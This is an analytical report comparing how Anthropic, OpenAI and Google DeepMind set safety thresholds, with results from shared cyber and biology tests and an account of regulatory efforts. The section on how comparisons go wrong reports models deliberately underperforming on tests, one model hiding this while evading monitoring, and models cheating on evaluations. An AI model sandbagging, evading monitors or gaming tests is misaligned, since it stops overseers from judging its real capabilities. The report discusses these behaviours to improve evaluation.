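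Google DeepMind argues that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole industry adopts them. This is true when several companies have equally good models, because a thief who can't steal one may steal another from a company with weaker security. But when one company is clearly ahead, a thief has no substitute for its model, so strong security at that company is effective even if no other company has it.

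Anthropic's rules for competitors recognise this. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes three situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- **Competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay its work until it can.
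- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could introduce something similar at comparable or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to catch up, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

The rules on delay apply only when Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors. If the evidence is unclear, or if one capable rival is careless, neither of the first two situations applies and Anthropic does not have to wait. The company admits that it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in.

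An Anthropic employee who defended the new policy in a personal capacity argued that the change was smaller than it seemed, because the company had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI also thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about such limits than to leave in place promises it would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had rules of this kind, so the main worry is that they will rely on those rules more often.

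Anthropic's rules became relevant in November 2026. Its AI research threshold is also its test for a "highly capable" model, so once the company had declared that threshold met, it had to consider whether it was in the lead. The appendix with these rules was still in the July version of the policy, 3.4.

OpenAI's labels are not enough to establish whether Anthropic had a clear lead. OpenAI did not rate Astra High in AI self-improvement, which might suggest that OpenAI was well behind, but that rating measures something different from Anthropic's threshold, and OpenAI had also announced its automated research intern. If Anthropic took the missing High rating as clear evidence of a lead, its rule would require it to delay its work until it could argue that the risk was contained. It would not have to delay if it gave more weight to the intern.

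## Could shared tests convert one company's thresholds into another's?

Shared tests could show which of two companies' thresholds is higher, and by roughly how much, but only if each company has firmly judged at least one model to be below its threshold and another to be above it. The published results do not yet allow this comparison for any two companies in the same domain. The best shared tests are in cybersecurity, where Anthropic has no threshold.

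### Working backwards from the companies' decisions

A company may not express its threshold as a number, but its decisions about real models reveal something about where the threshold lies. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a test of an ability that both companies' thresholds describe.
2. Give the test to models from both companies under the same conditions.
3. Record which models each company judged to be below its own threshold, and which above.
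4. For each company, take the highest score of a model below the threshold and the lowest score of a model above it. The threshold lies between these two scores.
5. Compare the two intervals.

The scores in this example are invented.

| Company | Model judged below | Model judged above | Where the threshold lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 | Between 40 and 55 |
| B | 50 | 70 | Between 50 and 70 |

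The intervals overlap between 50 and 55, so the two thresholds could be equal. Company B's threshold could also be up to 30 points higher than Company A's (70 − 40) or up to 5 points lower (55 − 50).

Company B's threshold is still probably higher. If every position within each interval is equally likely, Company A's threshold is higher in only about 4% of possible combinations (12.5 ÷ 300). But the positions may not be equally likely. Company B might have written its threshold for abilities just beyond those of its current models, which would put it nearer to 50 than to 70.

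One more model can settle the question, depending on its score and on what its maker decides.

| New decision | New intervals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B judges a model that scores 58 to be below | A: 40 to 55; B: 58 to 70 | B's threshold is higher by at least 3 points |
| A judges a model that scores 48 to be above | A: 40 to 48; B: 50 to 70 | B's threshold is higher by at least 2 points |
| A judges a model that scores 52 to be below | A: 52 to 55; B: 50 to 70 | Still undecided |

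In the last case, the model estimates Company A's threshold to within three points, but its interval for Company B's is too wide to tell which threshold is higher.

Precautionary decisions make the intervals wider. Suppose Company A had added safeguards to its 55-point model only because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The score of 55 would then no longer be an upper limit, and A's threshold could be anywhere above 40. If A later found that a model scoring 80 had crossed the threshold, A's interval would run from 40 to 80 and contain all of B's.

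This is a serious problem in biology, where all three companies' decisions in the summer of 2025 were precautions, so no number of tests on Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think can establish an upper limit for any company's threshold.

A company must also use the same definition for both decisions. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, so a model it judged in April and one it judged in June would provide limits for two different thresholds.

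### Claude and GPT models in the same simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and no active defenders. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

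In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5, which completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and for a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed it in 6 of 10. The difference could be due to chance, since two models that each had an even chance of success on every attempt would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a harder range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done, so anyone using the interval method would need to know which version the company had judged.

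*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones by July. The best two completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The technology site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best in AISI's July comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

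These results can indicate how one company would have labelled another's model, even where they can't convert one company's threshold into another's. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how models performed on 70 shorter hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which suggests that those two were similar to each other. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, so it would probably have treated Opus 4.6 as High too if it had built that model.

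### A harder network and OpenAI's Critical threshold

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a range with much stronger security. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it simulates a research company with three separate sets of Windows systems and automated protection against attacks. AISI did not plant a route through it. AISI told the models to obtain a form of an administrator's password from the research systems but gave them no hints.

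Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and the simulation had no security team to notice them.

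OpenAI had judged Sol to be High but not Critical, and Astra to be Critical, so the two models help locate the Critical threshold. The security company Irregular also tested both, and the table adds its results from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. CyScenarioBench is a set of ten long attack scenarios, and the last three rows are shorter challenges.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (below Critical) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
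|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

On Zero Energy, the threshold could be anywhere from a 0% to a 100% success rate, so the interval is almost useless. CyScenarioBench narrows it to between 27% and 59%. On evasion, the two models were equally good, with scores only one point apart, so something else must have led OpenAI to rate them differently. The narrow interval therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's threshold is at 51.5%.

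Tests of models between Sol and Astra could narrow these intervals. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber High, and if that model succeeded in 4 of 12 runs on Zero Energy, the lower limit would rise from 0% to 33%.

AISI's results also provide some outside support for the upper limit. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, an article on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which supports OpenAI's judgement that they are Critical.

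OpenAI's cyber threshold still cannot be compared with another company's. Anthropic has none, and Google DeepMind had judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its own, which gives only a lower limit for that threshold. No Gemini model appears in AISI's April chart of The Last Ones. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI promises to test other companies' models, but Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that AISI might not get access to some of them.

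### Why the choice of test matters

CAISI's results show that two reasonable tests can lead to different comparisons. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran several American models on two hacking tests. ExploitBench covers 41 vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser and awards points for increasingly powerful exploits. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

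| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |

Mythos Preview is 16.5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but about 5 points behind it on CTF-Archive, where the gap is small enough to be due to chance. If a company set its threshold at GPT-5.5's level of ability, Mythos Preview would be far above the threshold on ExploitBench but not on CTF-Archive.

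CAISI uses item response theory, a method developed for human exams, to combine several tests into one scale. Each model gets an ability, θ, and each task gets a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. If one model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%. The method can compare models that were given different tests, as long as other results link those tests. This would be very useful for the interval method, because companies rarely test all their models on the same tasks.

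However, using a single scale means assuming that the same tasks are hard for every model, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 seem to have different strengths. A company whose threshold depends mainly on a model's ability to develop exploits would have good reason to reject a combined score that also includes capture-the-flag challenges.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models in June and early July 2025 and published the results on 27 August. Neither was trying to compare its thresholds with the other's.

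*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which ran the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their external safety filters for the exercise. The tests mostly measured how the models tended to behave, such as whether they flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, leaked evidence of wrongdoing or helped with harmful requests.

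In the largest part of the work, a Claude model played the user in roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, and a second Claude model graded the behaviour. o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best models on most of the tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) tested how well Anthropic's models followed the right instructions when these conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, and avoided false statements and scheming.

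One of Anthropic's measures graded how willingly a model helped with terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, but not whether the help would have worked. The exercise did not measure how much the models improved novices' laboratory work, test them against either company's cyber thresholds or estimate how much they sped up AI research. It also left out Google DeepMind. Bowman and colleagues were not aiming for precise numerical comparisons, and warned that the absolute values of the conversation scores were not meaningful.

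This was a missed opportunity to compare thresholds, because Anthropic had just made its ASL-3 decision about Opus 4 and OpenAI was about to make its own decision about ChatGPT agent. If each company had run its biology tests on the other's models, outsiders could have learned whether one company's warning signs appeared at a lower level of ability than the other's.

### The same biology test, but no common cut-off

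The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a good candidate for a shared test in virology. It has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, focusing on why experiments fail. SecureBio, which runs the test, gave it to an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model scored 52.0%, more than any human expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outperformed all the experts. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes VCT as a leading reference point for discussions of biological risk from AI.

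These scores don't show where the companies' thresholds lie. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its critical capability level (CCL) for CBRN weapons. If it reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro, then a model can outscore every expert on VCT without reaching the CCL. But that would not show that the CCL is higher than OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI treats its models as High in biology as a precaution, so its threshold might also lie above the experts' scores.

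Published cut-offs would be more useful than the companies' final decisions, because they would show directly the score at which each company becomes concerned. But SecureBio's results don't include any company's cut-off. OpenAI sets warning scores for its automated tests, but has not published the one for Astra's debugging test. Google DeepMind publishes its test results in safety reports and model cards, but its framework does not list the scores that trigger alerts. Anthropic's framework does not tie its thresholds to particular tests.

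The companies could therefore have different cut-offs on the same test without outsiders knowing. Suppose one company becomes concerned when a model scores 25% on VCT, and another at 45%. A model that scored 35% would set off a warning at only the first company, while one that scored 52% would set off warnings at both. As models improve, more of them score above both cut-offs, so outsiders can learn less about such differences from the results.

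A newer chemistry test leaves models more room to improve. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions from Scale AI and CAISI (now called CAISSI). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. The questions are kept private so that developers can't train models on them. DualChem could help locate the three companies' chemical weapons thresholds if they all published their decisions about chemistry separately from biology, but OpenAI currently gives a single rating for both.

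### How a fair comparison can go wrong

Tests can become too easy before the companies have made enough decisions to compare. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as finding that models take only months to master tests that researchers had expected to last for years. In its set of shorter hacking tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because without the limit they succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt.

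Recording how much time and money a model needs can keep a test useful even after models pass it every time. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Researchers can also make a test harder. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt with more recent vulnerabilities.

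Unequal elicitation can also distort the comparison. AISI found that recent models gain more than older ones from a larger token limit, so the gap between them depends on the limit chosen. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in early July 2026, but its joint assessment with AISI later that month reports 24%. A difference that small doesn't matter when two models are 30 points apart, but it could reverse the order of two thresholds that are close together.

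A model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. Astra was able to hide that it was doing this when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. If the model is above the threshold, holding back can make the method put the threshold too low. Suppose a model that its maker has rightly judged to be above the threshold could score 75 but deliberately scores 60. The method would place the threshold below 60, although it might really be at 70. If a model below the threshold holds back, the interval becomes wider but still contains the threshold.

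Cheating has the opposite effect, because it can inflate the score of a model below the threshold and so push the lower limit above the threshold. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that AISI caught all five models it examined cheating on cyber tasks. On an older hacking test, CAISI found that GPT-5 had looked up a solution online in three cases and o3 in one. It found no such cases among the other models it tested, including Anthropic's.

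Some models cheat far more than others. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra tried to win points without doing the task in 0.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Testers who did not check for cheating could greatly overestimate one company's models while barely overestimating another's.

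Safeguards can make the most capable model look like the weakest. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, but its score on the questions it did answer was higher than GPT-5.5's. Leaving out refused questions is better than counting them as wrong, but still imperfect, because a model may refuse the hardest ones. Removing the models' outside filters, as CAISI did in its tests, doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the models could still refuse as a result of their training.

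The last difficulty would remain even if every score were accurate. The interval method assumes that a company always judges higher-scoring models to be more dangerous, but companies also weigh other evidence. A company might judge a model that scores 60 to be below its threshold and one that scores 55 to be above it, because the lower-scoring model is better at planning. The method would then produce no interval. Researchers could instead estimate how likely the company is to judge a model above the threshold at each score, but this would require many decisions, and each company has made only a few.

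Test scores also can't locate a threshold that depends partly on how people use a model, such as Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems.

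## Are companies, government institutes and laws bringing the categories together?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now largely agree on what a safety framework should contain, and laws increasingly specify which dangers it should cover. But there is not yet a capability threshold that all three must use, and since 2025 their own thresholds have diverged at least as much as they have converged.

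OpenAI argued for common limits on AI development in a post on 30 November 2026, writing that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". By then, companies and governments had been working on common standards for more than two years.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including all three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

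Each company could choose its own thresholds and define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with thresholds that had almost nothing in common.

The Seoul commitments also can't explain why the three frameworks resemble one another, because Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the summit opened. The approaching summit may have led Google DeepMind to publish sooner, but the commitments probably had more influence on companies that didn't yet have a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies by December 2025.

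Governments tried to go further at the same summit, where ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit in Paris. The Paris summit, held in February 2025, ended without any shared thresholds.

### Nine common elements and one common word

METR compared the twelve policies and identified nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, protection for model weights, and conditions for halting development. All twelve policies had safeguards on deployment, some form of oversight and a process for updates. Nine had capability thresholds, and seven described how the company would bring out a model's full abilities in tests. Only six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all nine elements in their policies.

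This is good evidence that the three companies follow a common procedure, but weaker evidence that they share categories, because two policies can both have capability thresholds and still set them very differently. METR also noted that some of the policies differ substantially.

The word "critical" has spread in a similar way. At least five of the twelve policies use it for a level or threshold, but with different meanings.

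| Company | What "critical" means |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The higher of two capability thresholds, for models that open up a new route to severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Any capability level at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards |
| Amazon | Any capability threshold at which a model could cause severe risks to public safety |
| Microsoft | The highest of four risk levels |
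| Meta | A risk threshold above "high", at which Meta stops development if it cannot reduce the risk |

Amazon and Google DeepMind use "critical" in fairly similar ways. But a model that reaches Google DeepMind's critical capability level (CCL) for biology may be rated High rather than Critical at OpenAI, so the shared word makes the frameworks look more alike than they are.

### What OpenAI borrowed from Anthropic and Meta

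OpenAI acknowledges borrowing directly from Anthropic and Meta, which explains some of the similarities. It borrowed procedures from Anthropic. OpenAI's Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's policy but don't determine where a threshold lies, so OpenAI could adopt them and keep its own definitions of High and Critical.

Meta had more influence on the categories themselves. Its framework, published in February 2025, covered outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Two months later OpenAI adopted nearly the same four criteria, with "severe" in place of "catastrophic", and added that the capability must be measurable.

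Meta's policy covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI dropped persuasion when it adapted the criteria for its own policy. This brought its categories closer to Meta's but further from those of Google DeepMind, which later added a threshold for manipulation.

Anthropic's policy has also become less like OpenAI's. In February 2026 Anthropic reorganised its policy around Risk Reports, which discuss capabilities and safeguards together. OpenAI's framework still requires separate reports on each, modelled on a version of Anthropic's policy that is no longer in force.

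### Anthropic's own verdict

Anthropic had hoped that other companies would adopt policies similar to its own and that the thresholds would create more agreement about risk. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would introduce safeguards, publish its evidence and use that evidence to persuade competitors and governments to act as well.

In its 2026 assessment, Anthropic said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within months, largely as it had hoped. It also credited voluntary policies like its own with informing early AI laws. But it concluded that the thresholds had created little consensus about risk.

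The main reason was that Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It could add safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave competitors and governments little reason to do the same. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that it was high. Laboratory studies might have settled the question, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the results arrived.

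This verdict deserves considerable weight, because Anthropic had an interest in reporting that its policy had worked. It also suggests that a common definition would not be enough, since all three companies could adopt Anthropic's wording and still disagree about the same model for the same reasons.

### What the Frontier Model Forum contributed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. OpenAI says it uses feedback from the Forum and other bodies, where appropriate, to assess which capabilities could cause severe harm. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

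These exchanges could help companies notice a danger at about the same time, whatever they call it. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because much of the information is confidential.

The Forum's 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds found a common core in the thresholds of six developers, which is probably the best evidence that informal coordination works. But the Forum was describing thresholds its members had already written, and it did not require them to adopt a single version. A shared description can become out of date as soon as one member revises its policy, and Anthropic has since reworded its lower weapons threshold and twice rewritten the higher one.

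### Institutes share tests, not pass marks

The agreements between companies and government institutes mostly concern access and testing. Two AI companies can give the same institute access to their models, and even use its tests, without agreeing on which result counts as dangerous.

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

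The institutes can advise a company on risks and safeguards, but the company still applies its own thresholds. OpenAI, for example, had designated Astra as Critical before AISI published the results from its hardest cyber range.

Shared testing can still bring labels closer together in clear cases. If AISI showed that two companies' models could both break into the same well-defended network, it would be awkward for one company to dismiss the result while the other called its model dangerous. Shared testing works less well when the evidence is ambiguous. It also requires both companies to have a threshold in the same field, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not both have one for cyberattacks.

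An international network of institutes, launched in November 2024, has focused on making tests comparable between countries. Its first joint exercise covered general academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. None of these corresponds to a company's danger threshold. A later exercise included hacking tasks. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

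Governments and companies promised to share more on 9 November 2026, at a remote meeting initiated by French president Emmanuel Macron. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a joint text supporting independent assessments, which should cover malicious use and loss of control. A public directory would collect the non-sensitive results.

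Such a directory could help outsiders estimate where the companies' thresholds lie, especially if it listed each company's decisions alongside its models' scores. But the French announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical cooperation but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

### Common risks in the European code

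The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further towards common categories by naming four risks that every signatory has to address. The code is voluntary, but all three companies have signed it, which helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table compares the four risks with the thresholds in the companies' main frameworks.

| Risk named in the code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
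|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Chemical and biological only | Chemical and biological only | All four kinds |
| Loss of control | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | None | Tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness |
| Cyber offence | None | High and Critical | One CCL |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | One CCL |

Only Google DeepMind's framework has some kind of threshold for all four risks named in the code, which may be one reason the company can keep everything in a single document. Automated AI research is not one of the four, although all three companies have thresholds for it. The code treats the ability to automate research as something that can contribute to risk.

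Signatories also have to define "risk tiers" for each risk, which are levels of how serious the risk from a model is. According to the wording METR quotes, they must define the tiers by capabilities, though they can add other measures, such as a model's inclinations or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached.

That last condition could be a problem for frameworks with only one or two levels. The highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is Critical, and Astra has reached it. To satisfy the code for a model like Astra, OpenAI would have to define a higher tier. Google DeepMind would need another tier once a Gemini model reached its single cyber CCL. Anthropic would have to define its cyber tiers outside its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

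The code could therefore lead all three companies to set measurable levels for the same four risks, but it lets each company choose the levels. One might set its first cyber tier at helping a beginner write malware, while another might set it at breaking into a hardened network without human help. Their "tier 1" labels for cyber offence would then not be equivalent.

### How American laws count catastrophic harm

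California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic harm numerically, which Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks do not. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

OpenAI's minimum for severe harm is about 40 times California's in deaths and injuries and 200 times in dollars, if its "thousands" of deaths or grave injuries means at least 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion.

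New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with a minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, including its figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the two states will have nearly the same definition.

California's definition is also narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Four invented incidents show how the two definitions differ.

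| Invented incident | Catastrophic under California's definition? | Severe under OpenAI's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert-level help with a chemical attack that kills 80 people | Yes | No |
| A model acting without human oversight launches a cyberattack that causes $5 billion in property damage | Yes | No |
| A hacker directs every step of a model's cyberattack, which causes $300 billion in property damage | Probably not, because a person is directing the model | Yes |
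| A model writes propaganda for a political group, leading to riots that kill 3,000 people | Probably not | Yes, but OpenAI has no persuasion threshold |

California's definition therefore sets lower numbers but does not cover every kind of incident that OpenAI's does. To satisfy both with one threshold, a company would have to combine California's numbers with OpenAI's wider range of incidents.

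The law also doesn't dictate where companies set their capability thresholds. Large developers must publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". California has given the companies a common measure of harm but left them to decide who gains the ability, what baseline to use, how much uplift is significant and what evidence they need.

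### Separate documents for legal duties

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, the separate document for its legal duties. It covers the four risks named in the code: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework narrows the company's disagreement with Google DeepMind about whether a safety framework should cover manipulation. It addresses manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not. But it doesn't bring back the old persuasion scale, and OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

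Anthropic uses public documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet similar duties, so it can assess cyber risks for European regulators without adding a cyber threshold to the RSP. This may be sensible, since the company doesn't have to rewrite its own policy every time a law changes. As a result, the companies' legal documents may become more alike while their main frameworks remain different.

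The comparison depends mainly on which document affects what a company does. Suppose OpenAI found that a model was extraordinarily good at manipulating voters. If the Frontier Governance Framework only required OpenAI to report the danger, that classification would matter less than a High rating in biology, which requires safeguards before release. If the framework also required OpenAI to hold back the model, it would restore much of what OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

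### How the main frameworks have moved

The companies' revisions since April 2025 don't show a consistent movement in either direction.

| Date | Change | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes its persuasion threshold | Closer to Anthropic, which has never had one |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a manipulation threshold | Further from both other companies |
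| February 2026 | Anthropic's new table of thresholds leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons | Closer to OpenAI, further from Google DeepMind |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stops listing cyber operations as a capability to investigate | Further from both other companies |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stops defining AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for future models | Further from frameworks with named levels |
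| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds tracked capability levels | A further kind of level that the other companies do not have |
| November 2026 | OpenAI describes its new safety cases | Closer to Google DeepMind in procedure |

In METR's December 2025 comparison, all three companies' frameworks still covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Two months later, Anthropic's framework no longer covered all of these areas.

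These differences may be temporary. The field is young, and companies may need to try several designs before settling on one. If one approach clearly works better, other companies may adopt it, as OpenAI adopted Anthropic's reports.

But the companies may not choose the same design, and they keep revising their frameworks before outsiders have had time to compare the results. In its planned rewrite, OpenAI might add levels above Critical, which would help it meet the European code's condition about unreached tiers. Or it might replace High and Critical with written arguments like Anthropic's, which would make the two companies' frameworks more alike.

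### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside specialists, called embedded evaluators, access similar to that of its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had since begun working with such evaluators.

An evaluator who had worked inside two companies could see whether they judged similar evidence in the same way, which public test results can't show. But the pledges are about access, and don't require a company to change a threshold if an evaluator finds that a competitor's is lower. Confidentiality may also prevent evaluators from comparing the companies publicly.

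On 29 September, six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This voluntary agreement also deals mainly with oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also promised to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls in place by 31 January 2027.

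None of the milestones announced on 3 December is a shared capability threshold. The auditors could check whether each company follows its own rules, but one company might pass under a strict threshold and another under a weak one.

### A joint standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed setting up their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

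*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had each published a plan for regulation. All three wanted independent testing and an American-led body, but they disagreed about the US government's role.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modelled their planned standards body on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, though its enforcement powers were still unclear.

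*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the proposed AI safety organization would develop criteria for deciding which models need evaluation and clarify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the organization would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

Criteria for which models to evaluate would give the companies a common threshold for starting tests, but not for declaring a model dangerous. Clarifying existing commitments could matter more. If the body defined "significant uplift", for example, or specified how much human help a cyberattack can involve and still count as "autonomous", it could bring the companies' decisions closer together without replacing their labels.

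There are good reasons for doubt. 李 reports concern that the body could make it harder for competitors, especially developers of open models, to help set standards. Someone previously involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work also questioned whether another organisation would solve the problem. As of early December 2026, there was no reliable report that the body had launched.

### One number for every company

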